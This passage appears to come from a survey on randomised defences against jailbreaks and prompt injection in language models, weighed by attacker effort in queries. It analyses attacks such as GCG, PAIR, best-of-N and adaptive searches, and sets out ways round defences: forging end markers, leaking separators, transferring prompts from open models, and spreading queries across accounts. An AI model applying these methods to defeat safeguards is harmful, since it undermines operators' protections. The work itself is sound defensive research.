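Its main overhead was lower answer quality. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of an older model, Vicuna won 72.2% of the comparisons without the defence and 25.4% with one randomly altered copy. Few operators would accept that loss to double the attacker's effort.

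More recent models handled the altered text better but gained little protection. SmoothLLM lowered GPT-5's win rate from 97.6% to 86.3%. The success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts prepared on the undefended model rose from 10.0% to 10.9%. On Gemini 3 Flash, the win rate fell from 98.4% to 90.3% and the attack's success rate from 29.4% to 22.8%.

Li and colleagues don't state how many copies RA-LLM used, and two of their results don't fit its original design. With the defence, Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval fell to 23.8%. As designed, RA-LLM returns the original answer or none, so it would have had to reject about two-thirds of harmless requests to cause that drop. On Llama 3, the success rate of AutoDAN prompts rose from 5.0% without a defence to 46.3% with RA-LLM, but a defence that can only withhold answers shouldn't make more attacks succeed. The tested version may instead have returned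 answers to the shortened requests.

We should therefore be careful about comparing RA-LLM's attack-effort ratio of between 9 and 14 on Vicuna with the original version's overhead ratio of about 1.4 in time, or 2.25 to 2.50 in money. If the tested version matched the original, the attacker's effort rose considerably more than the defender's on Vicuna, but only slightly more on some other models. Either way, a few hundred automated search iterations per success would not stop a determined attacker.

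### Random decoding settings and system prompts

A defender can avoid altering the request by randomising how the model chooses its words. Chen, Guo and Yan (2024), in *FlexLLM*, vary three settings each time the model runs. The first is the temperature $T$, which changes the probability of each possible next token $i$ according to its logit $f_i$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}}.$$

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Top-k sampling limits the choice to the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling limits it to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. Many jailbreaks work by making the model very likely to begin its reply cooperatively, after which it tends to continue in the same way. Changing these settings can make that opening less likely.

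FlexLLM also draws the system prompt at random from a pool of rephrased versions. It needs one call per request and no retraining, though the defender must test many settings on each model beforehand. Chen, Guo and Yan report that it has lower inference overhead than other defences and comparable answer quality. In their 2024 tests on five small open models, it lowered attack success rates from as much as 74% to as little as 0%, and on three of the models it was the most effective of the defences compared.

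The attacker in their threat model prepares prompts on a different model and has no access to the target, so the query budget for searching the target is zero. This leaves out an attacker who retries. If the defence chooses setting $i$ with probability $w_i$, and an attack succeeds under that setting with probability $s_i$, each attempt succeeds with probability

$$\sum_i w_i s_i.$$

When a defence chooses its settings at random, an attack's average success rate can't be lower than its rate under the safest setting. Suppose an attack never works under nine equally likely settings but works 20% of the time under a tenth. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of success, and the attacker has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within 35 attempts. Using one of the nine safe settings every time would block that attack. Randomising is better only if attackers could find a prompt that works against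 the fixed setting.

### Choosing among several models' answers

*Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) presented an earlier design that combined the outputs of several models with an analysis step to filter out unsafe answers and unhelpful refusals. In tests with eight chatbots, the attack success rate fell from 37.5% to 0% and the refusal rate from 50% to 0%. These figures may come from a very small test, since 37.5% and 50% are exactly three and four out of eight.

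If the service runs all eight models before choosing, each request takes eight calls plus the analysis, for an overhead ratio of more than 8. If it runs them at the same time, the user waits for the slowest model and then for the analysis. The tests used existing adversarial prompts, not ones designed for this system, with no stated query budget. An adaptive attacker would have to get at least one model to give an answer that the filter accepts. Adding more models could help this attacker by providing more possible answers, so security depends heavily on the filter.

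### Random separators against prompt injection

A defender can mark where untrusted text begins and ends to protect a model against prompt injection. If the markers are always the same, an attacker who learns them can include a false end marker, so that the model treats whatever follows as the operator's instructions. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, a method that chooses a random pair of markers, called a separator, for every request.

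They began with 100 handmade separators, kept the 20 that best withstood strong attacks, and had a language model generate variations over several rounds. This produced 84 separators. The best were long, used repeated plain characters, and explicitly labelled the beginning and end. No separator with emoji kept those attacks' success rate below 10%.

An injection can succeed because the attacker guesses the separator, or because the model follows the injected instruction even though it is clearly inside the markers. With $n$ separators and an average probability $\bar P$ that an injection works despite a wrong guess, Wang and colleagues give the total for an attacker who knows the list as

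$$P_w=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar P.$$

The expected number of attempts, if the attacker can keep retrying, is $1/P_w$.

| Separators | Success despite a wrong guess | Total chance per attempt | Expected attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 84 | 5% | 6.1% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5.1% | 20 |
| Unlimited | 5% | 5.0% | 20 |
| 84 | 1% | 2.2% | 46 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.1% | 91 |

If an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding even when the attacker guesses the wrong separator, increasing the number of separators from 84 to infinity would raise the expected number of attempts only from 16 to 20. Making the model less likely to follow instructions inside the separators would help much more.

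The formula also allows only one guess per message. The list is public and has just 6.4 bits of entropy, so an attacker could put many of the possible end markers into one document. If the model accepted the correct one and ignored the rest, the attacker would no longer need to guess.

The defence uses one call per request and adds 0.06 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues tested it on an agent that summarises text, using 1,200 attack samples based on 12 known methods. The attack success rate was 1.8% on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3. They used a formula to analyse an attacker who knows the list, but did not run a search against the defence, so there is no adaptive query budget to report.

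### A new separator for every request

An attacker who learns a separator from a fixed list can keep using it. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, generate a new pair of separators for each request from the time, a session identifier and a random number, so an attacker can't reuse a leaked one. Each separator contains 24 characters that an outsider can't predict, equivalent to 96 bits, which makes guessing hopeless.

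In tests in May 2026, they submitted two fixed attack texts 100 times each and the other fixed texts 30 times each. The table gives success rates for the attacks whose results changed most, and for one attack on a second model.

| Attack and model | Separator from the list | New separator each time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disguised spelling with urgent wording, Llama 3.3 | 88% | 38% |
| The same attack, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 38% |
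| Instruction split into parts, Llama 3.3 | 87% | 13% |
| Several methods combined, Llama 3.3 | 40% | 20% |

The differences on DeepSeek and for the combined attack were small enough to be due to chance. The 87% for the split instruction is far above the 8.2% average that Wang and colleagues had reported for the original defence on Llama 3.3. An average over many attacks is a poor measure of the risk from an adaptive attacker, who would choose the one that works best.

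The improvements on Llama probably don't come from unpredictability. Both tests used the same attack texts, which were not tailored to any of the separators, so drawing a separator from a list gave the defence no advantage. The new markers also look different from the old ones and may work better as boundaries for the model. Dorzhiev and Liu could check this by testing a single fixed separator in the new format. If it worked equally well against these texts, the benefit would come from the format, and randomisation would matter only when an attacker might guess the separator or learn it from a leak.

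New separators did make leaks less useful. One attack caused the model to reveal its separator in 47% of trials with the fixed list and in none with new separators. Another attack, a direct request to repeat the markers, worked every time under both methods, but a leaked new separator was out of date by the next request.

Dorzhiev and Liu report that the defence adds 2.7 microseconds, although the timings they list imply 2.7 milliseconds. Either delay is negligible because a model response typically takes more than half a second. On 100 harmless tasks, a judge model gave average scores of 5.00 out of 5 with new separators and 4.96 with no defence.

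They did not test an attacker who revises the text after each failure. Even without revision, the disguised attack on Llama would need only 2.6 submissions on average to succeed against new separators. Since an undefended attack takes at least one submission, the attack-cost ratio for this text is at most 2.6.

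## Attack cost in inference calls on language models

Suppose one language model complies with a harmful request at once, while another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If an attacker is allowed ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Risk Under Pressure* to argue that a success rate means little unless we know how much effort the attack took. This matters especially for randomised defences, which often work by making attackers try more times.

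Three measures from 2026 account for attack effort. In June, Ehghaghi and colleagues proposed risk-compute curves, which plot attack success against computation. In August, Miah and colleagues published the Defense Robustness Index, which is the attack-cost ratio under another name. In October, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) proposed a measure that lowers the score of attacks that query the target repeatedly.

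| | Risk-compute curve | Defense Robustness Index | Step-discounted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of effort | Arithmetic operations | Turns, attempts or iterations, depending on the attack | Calls to the target after the first |
| Attacker's own model | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Gradient computations | Counted | No gradient attacks in the tests | Not counted |
| Judge that checks for success | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |
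| Failed goals | Counted up to the budget | Counted up to the attack's limit | Score zero, however many calls they took |

### Counting every operation

A language model with $N$ parameters takes about $2NL$ arithmetic operations to process $L$ tokens. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this rule to every model the attack uses. With a budget of $\lambda$ steps, let $E_i(\lambda)$ be the operations spent on goal $i$ up to its first success, or over all $\lambda$ steps if the attack never succeeds. The average effort per goal over $n$ goals is

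$$\bar C(\lambda)=\frac{E_1(\lambda)+E_2(\lambda)+\dots+E_n(\lambda)}{n}.$$

The curve plots the success rate against $\bar C(\lambda)$ as the budget grows.

PAIR, the attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each failure, uses three models per iteration. The table gives an invented example with lengths and model sizes similar to those in the experiments.

| Part of the iteration | Parameters | Tokens | Operations (trillions) |
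|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacker's model reads the last reply and rewrites the prompt | 7 billion | 1,000 | 14 |
| Target answers | 8 billion | 250 | 4 |
| Judge reads the answer and its instructions | 8 billion | 2,000 | 32 |
| Total | | | 50 |

This search iteration takes three inference calls, but only one goes to the target, which accounts for 8% of the computation. If the defender runs ten altered copies of each prompt, as SmoothLLM can, the target's computation rises from 4 to 40 trillion operations and the total from 50 to 86 trillion. A defence with an overhead ratio of ten therefore makes each of the attacker's iterations take only 1.7 times as much computation. On a hosted service, the provider runs the extra copies, so the attacker's own computation doesn't change.

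GCG uses gradients to improve a string of characters. In these experiments, each step ran 128 candidate strings through the target and computed one gradient, which Ehghaghi and colleagues count as three more runs. With 100 tokens per run and an 8-billion-parameter target, a step takes about 210 trillion operations, or 246 trillion including the answer and the judge. That is about five times as much computation as the PAIR iteration, although both count as one step.

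### The cheapest attack sets the cost

Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise each curve by the average computation used per goal when the attack has succeeded on half of the goals. The table gives this figure, in trillions of operations, for attacks of up to ten steps. At each step, the template attack disguises the request with one of eight standard templates, chosen at random.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
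|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Never reached half | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| The same model with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

These totals look too low. For another 8-billion-parameter model, which had no safety training, the reported figures are 9.2 for templates and 59.3 for GCG. Reaching half of the goals takes at least one step, and by the formulas a single step takes about 36 for templates and 246 for GCG. Both reported figures are low by a factor of about four, so they may share a scaling error, which would not affect the comparisons between attacks.

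Attacking the larger Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much effort with GCG, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. Part of the GCG increase is unrelated to resistance, because each step takes about five times as much computation on the larger model. The rest comes from needing more steps.

An attacker who can choose will use whichever working attack needs the fewest inference calls. The extra safety training on Qwen3 raised that minimum by only 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5 calls. It also made the model more vulnerable to GCG, whose success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings unlike anything in that training. An evaluation using only PAIR would have missed this weakness and overstated the increase in effort.

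The effort also depends on the attacker's goal. Against the safety-trained model, template attacks needed about five times as much computation to achieve half of the harassment and bullying goals, the most resistant category, as to achieve half of the cybercrime goals, the least resistant.

### The index for a defence that reasons

Miah and colleagues measure effort in whatever unit suits each attack, so the Defense Robustness Index can't rank attacks by effort. The table gives their results for TRACE on 120 goals and the ratio implied by the success rates alone.

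| Attack | Unit of effort | Success without and with TRACE | Ratio from success rates alone | Index |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X-Teaming | Turns | 90.8% → 20.8% | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Crescendo | Turns | 74.2% → 14.2% | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| ActorAttack | Attempts | 45.0% → 4.2% | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | Iterations | 98.3% → 21.7% | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| ICON | Reformulations | 86.7% → 1.7% | 51 | 121.9 |
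| FITD | Attempts | 80.8% → 20.0% | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| AMA | Iterations | 48.3% → 19.2% | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Most of the increase comes from the lower success rates. Effort per goal rose by a factor of 1 to 2.5, partly because each attack has a limit that keeps it from putting much more effort into a difficult goal.

ICON's index of 121.9 is very uncertain because it is based on only two successes in 120 goals (1.7%). One more success would make the index about 81, and one fewer would make it about 244. The figures for the other attacks are based on 5 to 26 successes with TRACE.

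TRACE is not randomised, but on this index it raises attackers' effort by more than SmoothLLM or RA-LLM did in most of the tests in the previous section. The comparison is loose because the attacks differ. TRACE also adds an average of 251 tokens of reasoning before each reply in an ordinary conversation. With TRACE, the model still answered 93% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, about the same as without it.

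### A discount for repeated calls

Menon and Cheng focus on calls to the target because each one gives the service another chance to notice the attack. If an attack on goal $i$ succeeds after $K_i$ calls beyond the first, out of at most $N$, its score is

$$Z_i = 1-c\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2.$$

The step-discounted success rate is the average score over all goals, where a failed attack scores zero. Menon and Cheng set $c=0.2$, so any successful attack scores at least 0.8.

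| Target | GCG, up to 250 steps | PAIR, up to 20 steps | Single persuasive prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna | 54.0% → 45.3% | 17.0% → 13.6% | 16.2%, unchanged |
| Mistral | 46.0% → 39.0% | 31.0% → 24.8% | 25.0%, unchanged |
| Zephyr | 53.0% → 45.1% | 60.0% → 48.0% | 60.8%, unchanged |

PAIR's discounted rate is exactly 80% of its ordinary rate on all three models. The experiments evidently counted every success as taking the full 20 steps, so the discounted rate does not show how soon PAIR succeeded. For GCG, the discounts imply that the best strings typically appeared 87% to 90% of the way through the search.

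The discount is also small compared with the difference in effort. An attack that always succeeds on its 250th call scores 80%, while one that needs a single call but works on only 79% of goals scores 79%. Most attackers would prefer the second. A higher $c$ would change that ranking, but the right value depends on how likely the service is to notice each call, which Menon and Cheng don't measure. Reporting the average number of calls alongside the success rate would be simpler and would let readers decide how heavily to penalise each call.

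### How success grows with attempts

If goal $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, the average success rate after $N$ attempts per goal is

$$S(N)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right].$$

In an invented set of goals, 20% have $p=0.5$, 30% have $p=0.05$, 30% have $p=0.005$ and 20% are impossible, so the average $p$ is 0.1165. The table compares this mixture with a set in which every goal has $p=0.1165$. In both, the attacker stops working on a goal after achieving it.

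| Attempts allowed per goal | Success, equal goals | Success, mixed goals | Attempts per success, mixed goals |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 8.6 |
| 10 | 71% | 33% | 23 |
| 100 | 100% | 62% | 81 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 80% | 333 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 80% | 2,583 |

When all goals are equally difficult, each success takes 8.6 attempts on average, whatever the budget. When difficulty varies, early successes take few attempts, but the attacker then uses more and more attempts on goals that are difficult or impossible. The average number of attempts per success therefore depends on when the attacker gives up. An attack-cost ratio also depends on this, because a defence may change which goals are impossible.

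Best-of-N sampling, which John Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a simple way to make many attempts. The attacker randomly alters the same request up to $N$ times and stops when one version works. They reported that success approximately followed a power law over a wide range of $N$:

$$-\ln S(N)\approx aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results.

Differences in difficulty can produce such a law. Suppose the values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of goals that still fail after $N$ attempts is

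$$\int_0^1(1-p)^N\,dp=\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

For any single goal, the chance of still failing falls exponentially with the number of attempts $N$, but the average across goals falls only as about $1/N$, because the hardest goals make up a growing share of those left. When few goals are left, $-\ln S$ almost equals the share that still fail, where $S$ is the success rate, so this is a power law with $b=1$. With more very hard goals, $b$ would be smaller. The power law can't hold indefinitely if some goals are impossible, because it approaches 100% success. A fit to small budgets can't rule out impossible goals.

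Miah and colleagues report success rates for the AutoDAN-Turbo attack at three budgets. The predictions in the table assume the same $p$ for every goal, chosen to match the result for three attempts.

| Target | 3 attempts | 5 attempts (predicted) | 10 attempts (predicted) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1, no defence | 67.5% | 81.7% (84.6%) | 90.8% (97.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 with TRACE | 11.7% | 21.7% (18.7%) | 38.3% (33.9%) |
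| Qwen3 with TRACE | 5.8% | 10.0% (9.5%) | 16.7% (18.0%) |

Without the defence, success was levelling off at ten attempts. With TRACE, it was still rising almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so the test ended too early to show whether TRACE permanently protects most goals or mainly delays the attacker.

### Successes that don't repeat

Searches need a judge to decide when an attempt has worked, and the judge can be wrong. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four published attacks, including best-of-N and PAIR, and counted a finished jailbreak as a success only if the judge rated it harmful ten times in a row. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict, with PAIR's falling from 96% to 80%.

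The whole drop in success rates came from the judge, a language model that chose its verdicts partly at random, and not from variation in the target model's answers. When Monteuuis and colleagues removed the judge's randomness, requiring ten verdicts gave the same success rates as requiring one.

Such errors make attacks appear to need fewer calls than they do, especially attacks with large budgets. If the judge wrongly rates 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at an impossible goal has a 63% chance of at least one false success. In best-of-N sampling, each candidate is another chance for the judge to err as well as the target, and the runs here allowed up to 10,000 candidates.

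The attacker can reduce this risk by requiring several harmful verdicts before stopping. When the search required ten, the share of jailbreaks that later passed ten checks rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. The extra checks take more inference calls, but mostly for candidates that have already passed once.

Monteuuis and colleagues also found that commercial models' answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, which should make the model choose the most likely word every time. Over ten repetitions of 20 harmless prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers 98.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%. An attacker who resubmits a prompt may therefore benefit from randomness that nobody added as a defence.

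### 800 queries against language-model defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The designers of most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

The prompt injection attacks mainly used an evolutionary search. One language model proposed eight new attack texts at a time, based on earlier ones. The search tried them on the defended system, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10. Those scores let the search build on attacks that nearly worked, which a record of only success or failure would not allow. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, but progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200.

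The table gives results for two of the models tested. The medians cover only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: success | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: success | Median queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks out the trusted text) | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
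| PIGuard (filters suspicious text) | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

Leaving out failed searches makes the defences look less effective than they were. With PIGuard on Gemini, the median for successful searches rose from 13 to 46 queries, a factor of 3.5. But 29% of searches failed, and if each of those used all 800 queries, the attacker needed roughly 370 queries per success, 29 times as many as without the defence. If the attacker had given up after 200 queries, and few successes came later than that, the factor would be about 10. These estimates are rough because they treat the median as an average.

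Nasr and colleagues do not describe any of the 12 defences as drawing a new random setting for each request. The closest are two that depend on information hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. The optimised attack redefined the task without interfering with the key, so the attacker did not need to guess it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden, harmless request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with it.

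These results are therefore only indirect evidence about randomised defences, but they show that hiding a value helps little if the attack can succeed without it. This is also the main limit on random separators. The median of 13 queries is a starting point for estimating effort. If a randomised defence increased it tenfold, the attacker would need about 130 queries, well within the budget of this search.

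An attacker's effort can include model training and people's time as well as queries. For some defences, Nasr and colleagues trained the attacking model, using 32 sessions of five attempts for each example and updating the model's parameters between rounds. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The participants needed fewer queries overall, but a count of inference calls doesn't include their time.

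### Fifteen rounds against an agent

An attacker's success rate can also rise over repeated rounds when the defended model has no memory of earlier ones. Jain, Hartmann and Li tested this in the benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* (ICML 2026). A language model attacked AI agents in 21 scenarios and could revise its approach after each reply, while the agents treated every message as new. The success rate rose from 0–1% on the first message to 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds.

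Repetition alone could explain much of the increase. An attack with a 1% chance of success per round succeeds 14% of the time over 15 independent rounds, and one with a 1.4% chance succeeds 19% of the time. The increase is therefore not clear evidence that the attackers learned from the replies. Extra attempts also mattered much more than feedback in the experiments by Bayoumi and colleagues described in the previous section.

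Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. The strongest defender also varied by scenario. Attacks succeeded less often overall against Claude Opus 4.6 than against GPT-5.4, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. An attacker who can choose the target or the task may therefore need much less effort than you would expect from average success rates.

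### Raising effort without randomness

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran an adaptive prompt-injection attack against several defences in *PIArena*. The attack rewrites an injected instruction using ten strategies, then revises the text according to whether the defence blocked it or the model ignored it. On a question-answering dataset, the attack averaged 1.0 to 1.9 iterations against six defences and 4.6 against SecAlign++, which trains the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text.

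SecAlign++ does not rely on randomness, yet it increased the attacker's effort by more than the iteration count reflects, because only 30% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 84% to 100% for the other six defences. Dividing iterations by success rate gives about 15 iterations per success against SecAlign++ and 1.0 against PromptArmor, the weakest defence. An iteration can include many calls to the target, since the attack revises a text for each of its ten strategies. Geng and colleagues still report an average of about 8 seconds per attack.

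The overhead of SecAlign++ is mainly lost accuracy. On the same dataset, the share of ordinary questions the model answered satisfactorily fell from 99% to 76%. The protection also depends on the attack. On a set of news summaries, GCG succeeded 63% of the time without a defence and 86% with SecAlign++. As with the safety-trained Qwen3 model, training against one type of attack may have made another easier.

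### What changes the price of a search

Sending queries in parallel saves time without reducing the number of calls. An attacker using best-of-N can submit every version at once, though if an early one succeeds, the remaining calls are wasted. A search that uses replies to choose its next queries has to wait for each round to finish. With eight candidates per round, the 800-query search takes 100 rounds. Nasr and colleagues suspect that extra queries would help more in parallel searches than in longer ones.

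An attacker who reuses a successful prompt needs fewer calls per success on average, because the search happens only once. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker makes 500 calls on a private copy of a model to find a prompt that works on half of all submissions. A single success then takes 502 calls on average, but 1,000 successes take only 2.5 calls each. If a randomised defence cuts the prompt's success rate from 50% to 5%, the average for a single success rises only to 520 calls, while the average over 1,000 successes rises about eightfold, to 20.5 calls each. Against an attacker who searches privately, this defence therefore does little to prevent a single success but hinders mass reuse. The benefit disappears if the attacker can find a prompt that works under most of the defence's random draws.

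Attackers can also search on an open model and try the results on a closed one, which avoids the closed service's charges and monitoring until the attack is ready. Ehghaghi and colleagues transferred GCG strings to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model, and succeeded on 15% of goals. Success levelled off after the first few steps, so further computation on the open model did not help. How much computation the transfer saved is unclear, because the paper names two different open models as the source, one 16 times as large as the other.

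Cheaper inference lowers the attacker's bill but doesn't change the attack-cost ratio. If a defence makes an attack eight times as expensive, the attack falls back to its original cost once the price of a call has halved three times. The defender's overhead also gets cheaper, but the defence provides less protection. A defence that relies on the attacker's costs therefore needs regular reassessment, even if nobody invents a better attack.

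Rate limits mainly add delay. With a limit of 50 queries a day per account, an 800-query search takes 16 days from one account, or one day from 16 accounts. A search that needs only 13 queries isn't affected.

Account bans can add a real cost to each failure. An attack that succeeds with probability $p$ fails $(1-p)/p$ times on average before each success. If the service bans the account after a failed attempt with probability $d$, the attacker loses an average of

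$$\frac{d(1-p)}{p}$$

accounts per success. With $d=0.1$, a defence that reduces $p$ from 0.20 to 0.05 raises this from 0.4 accounts to 1.9. Randomised defences and bans therefore reinforce each other, provided that new accounts are hard to get and the service can recognise failed attacks. Bans also affect honest users whose requests look suspicious, so a high $d$ may bring an overhead of its own. Menon and Cheng's case for counting calls depends on this kind of detection, but they leave its effectiveness for others to test.
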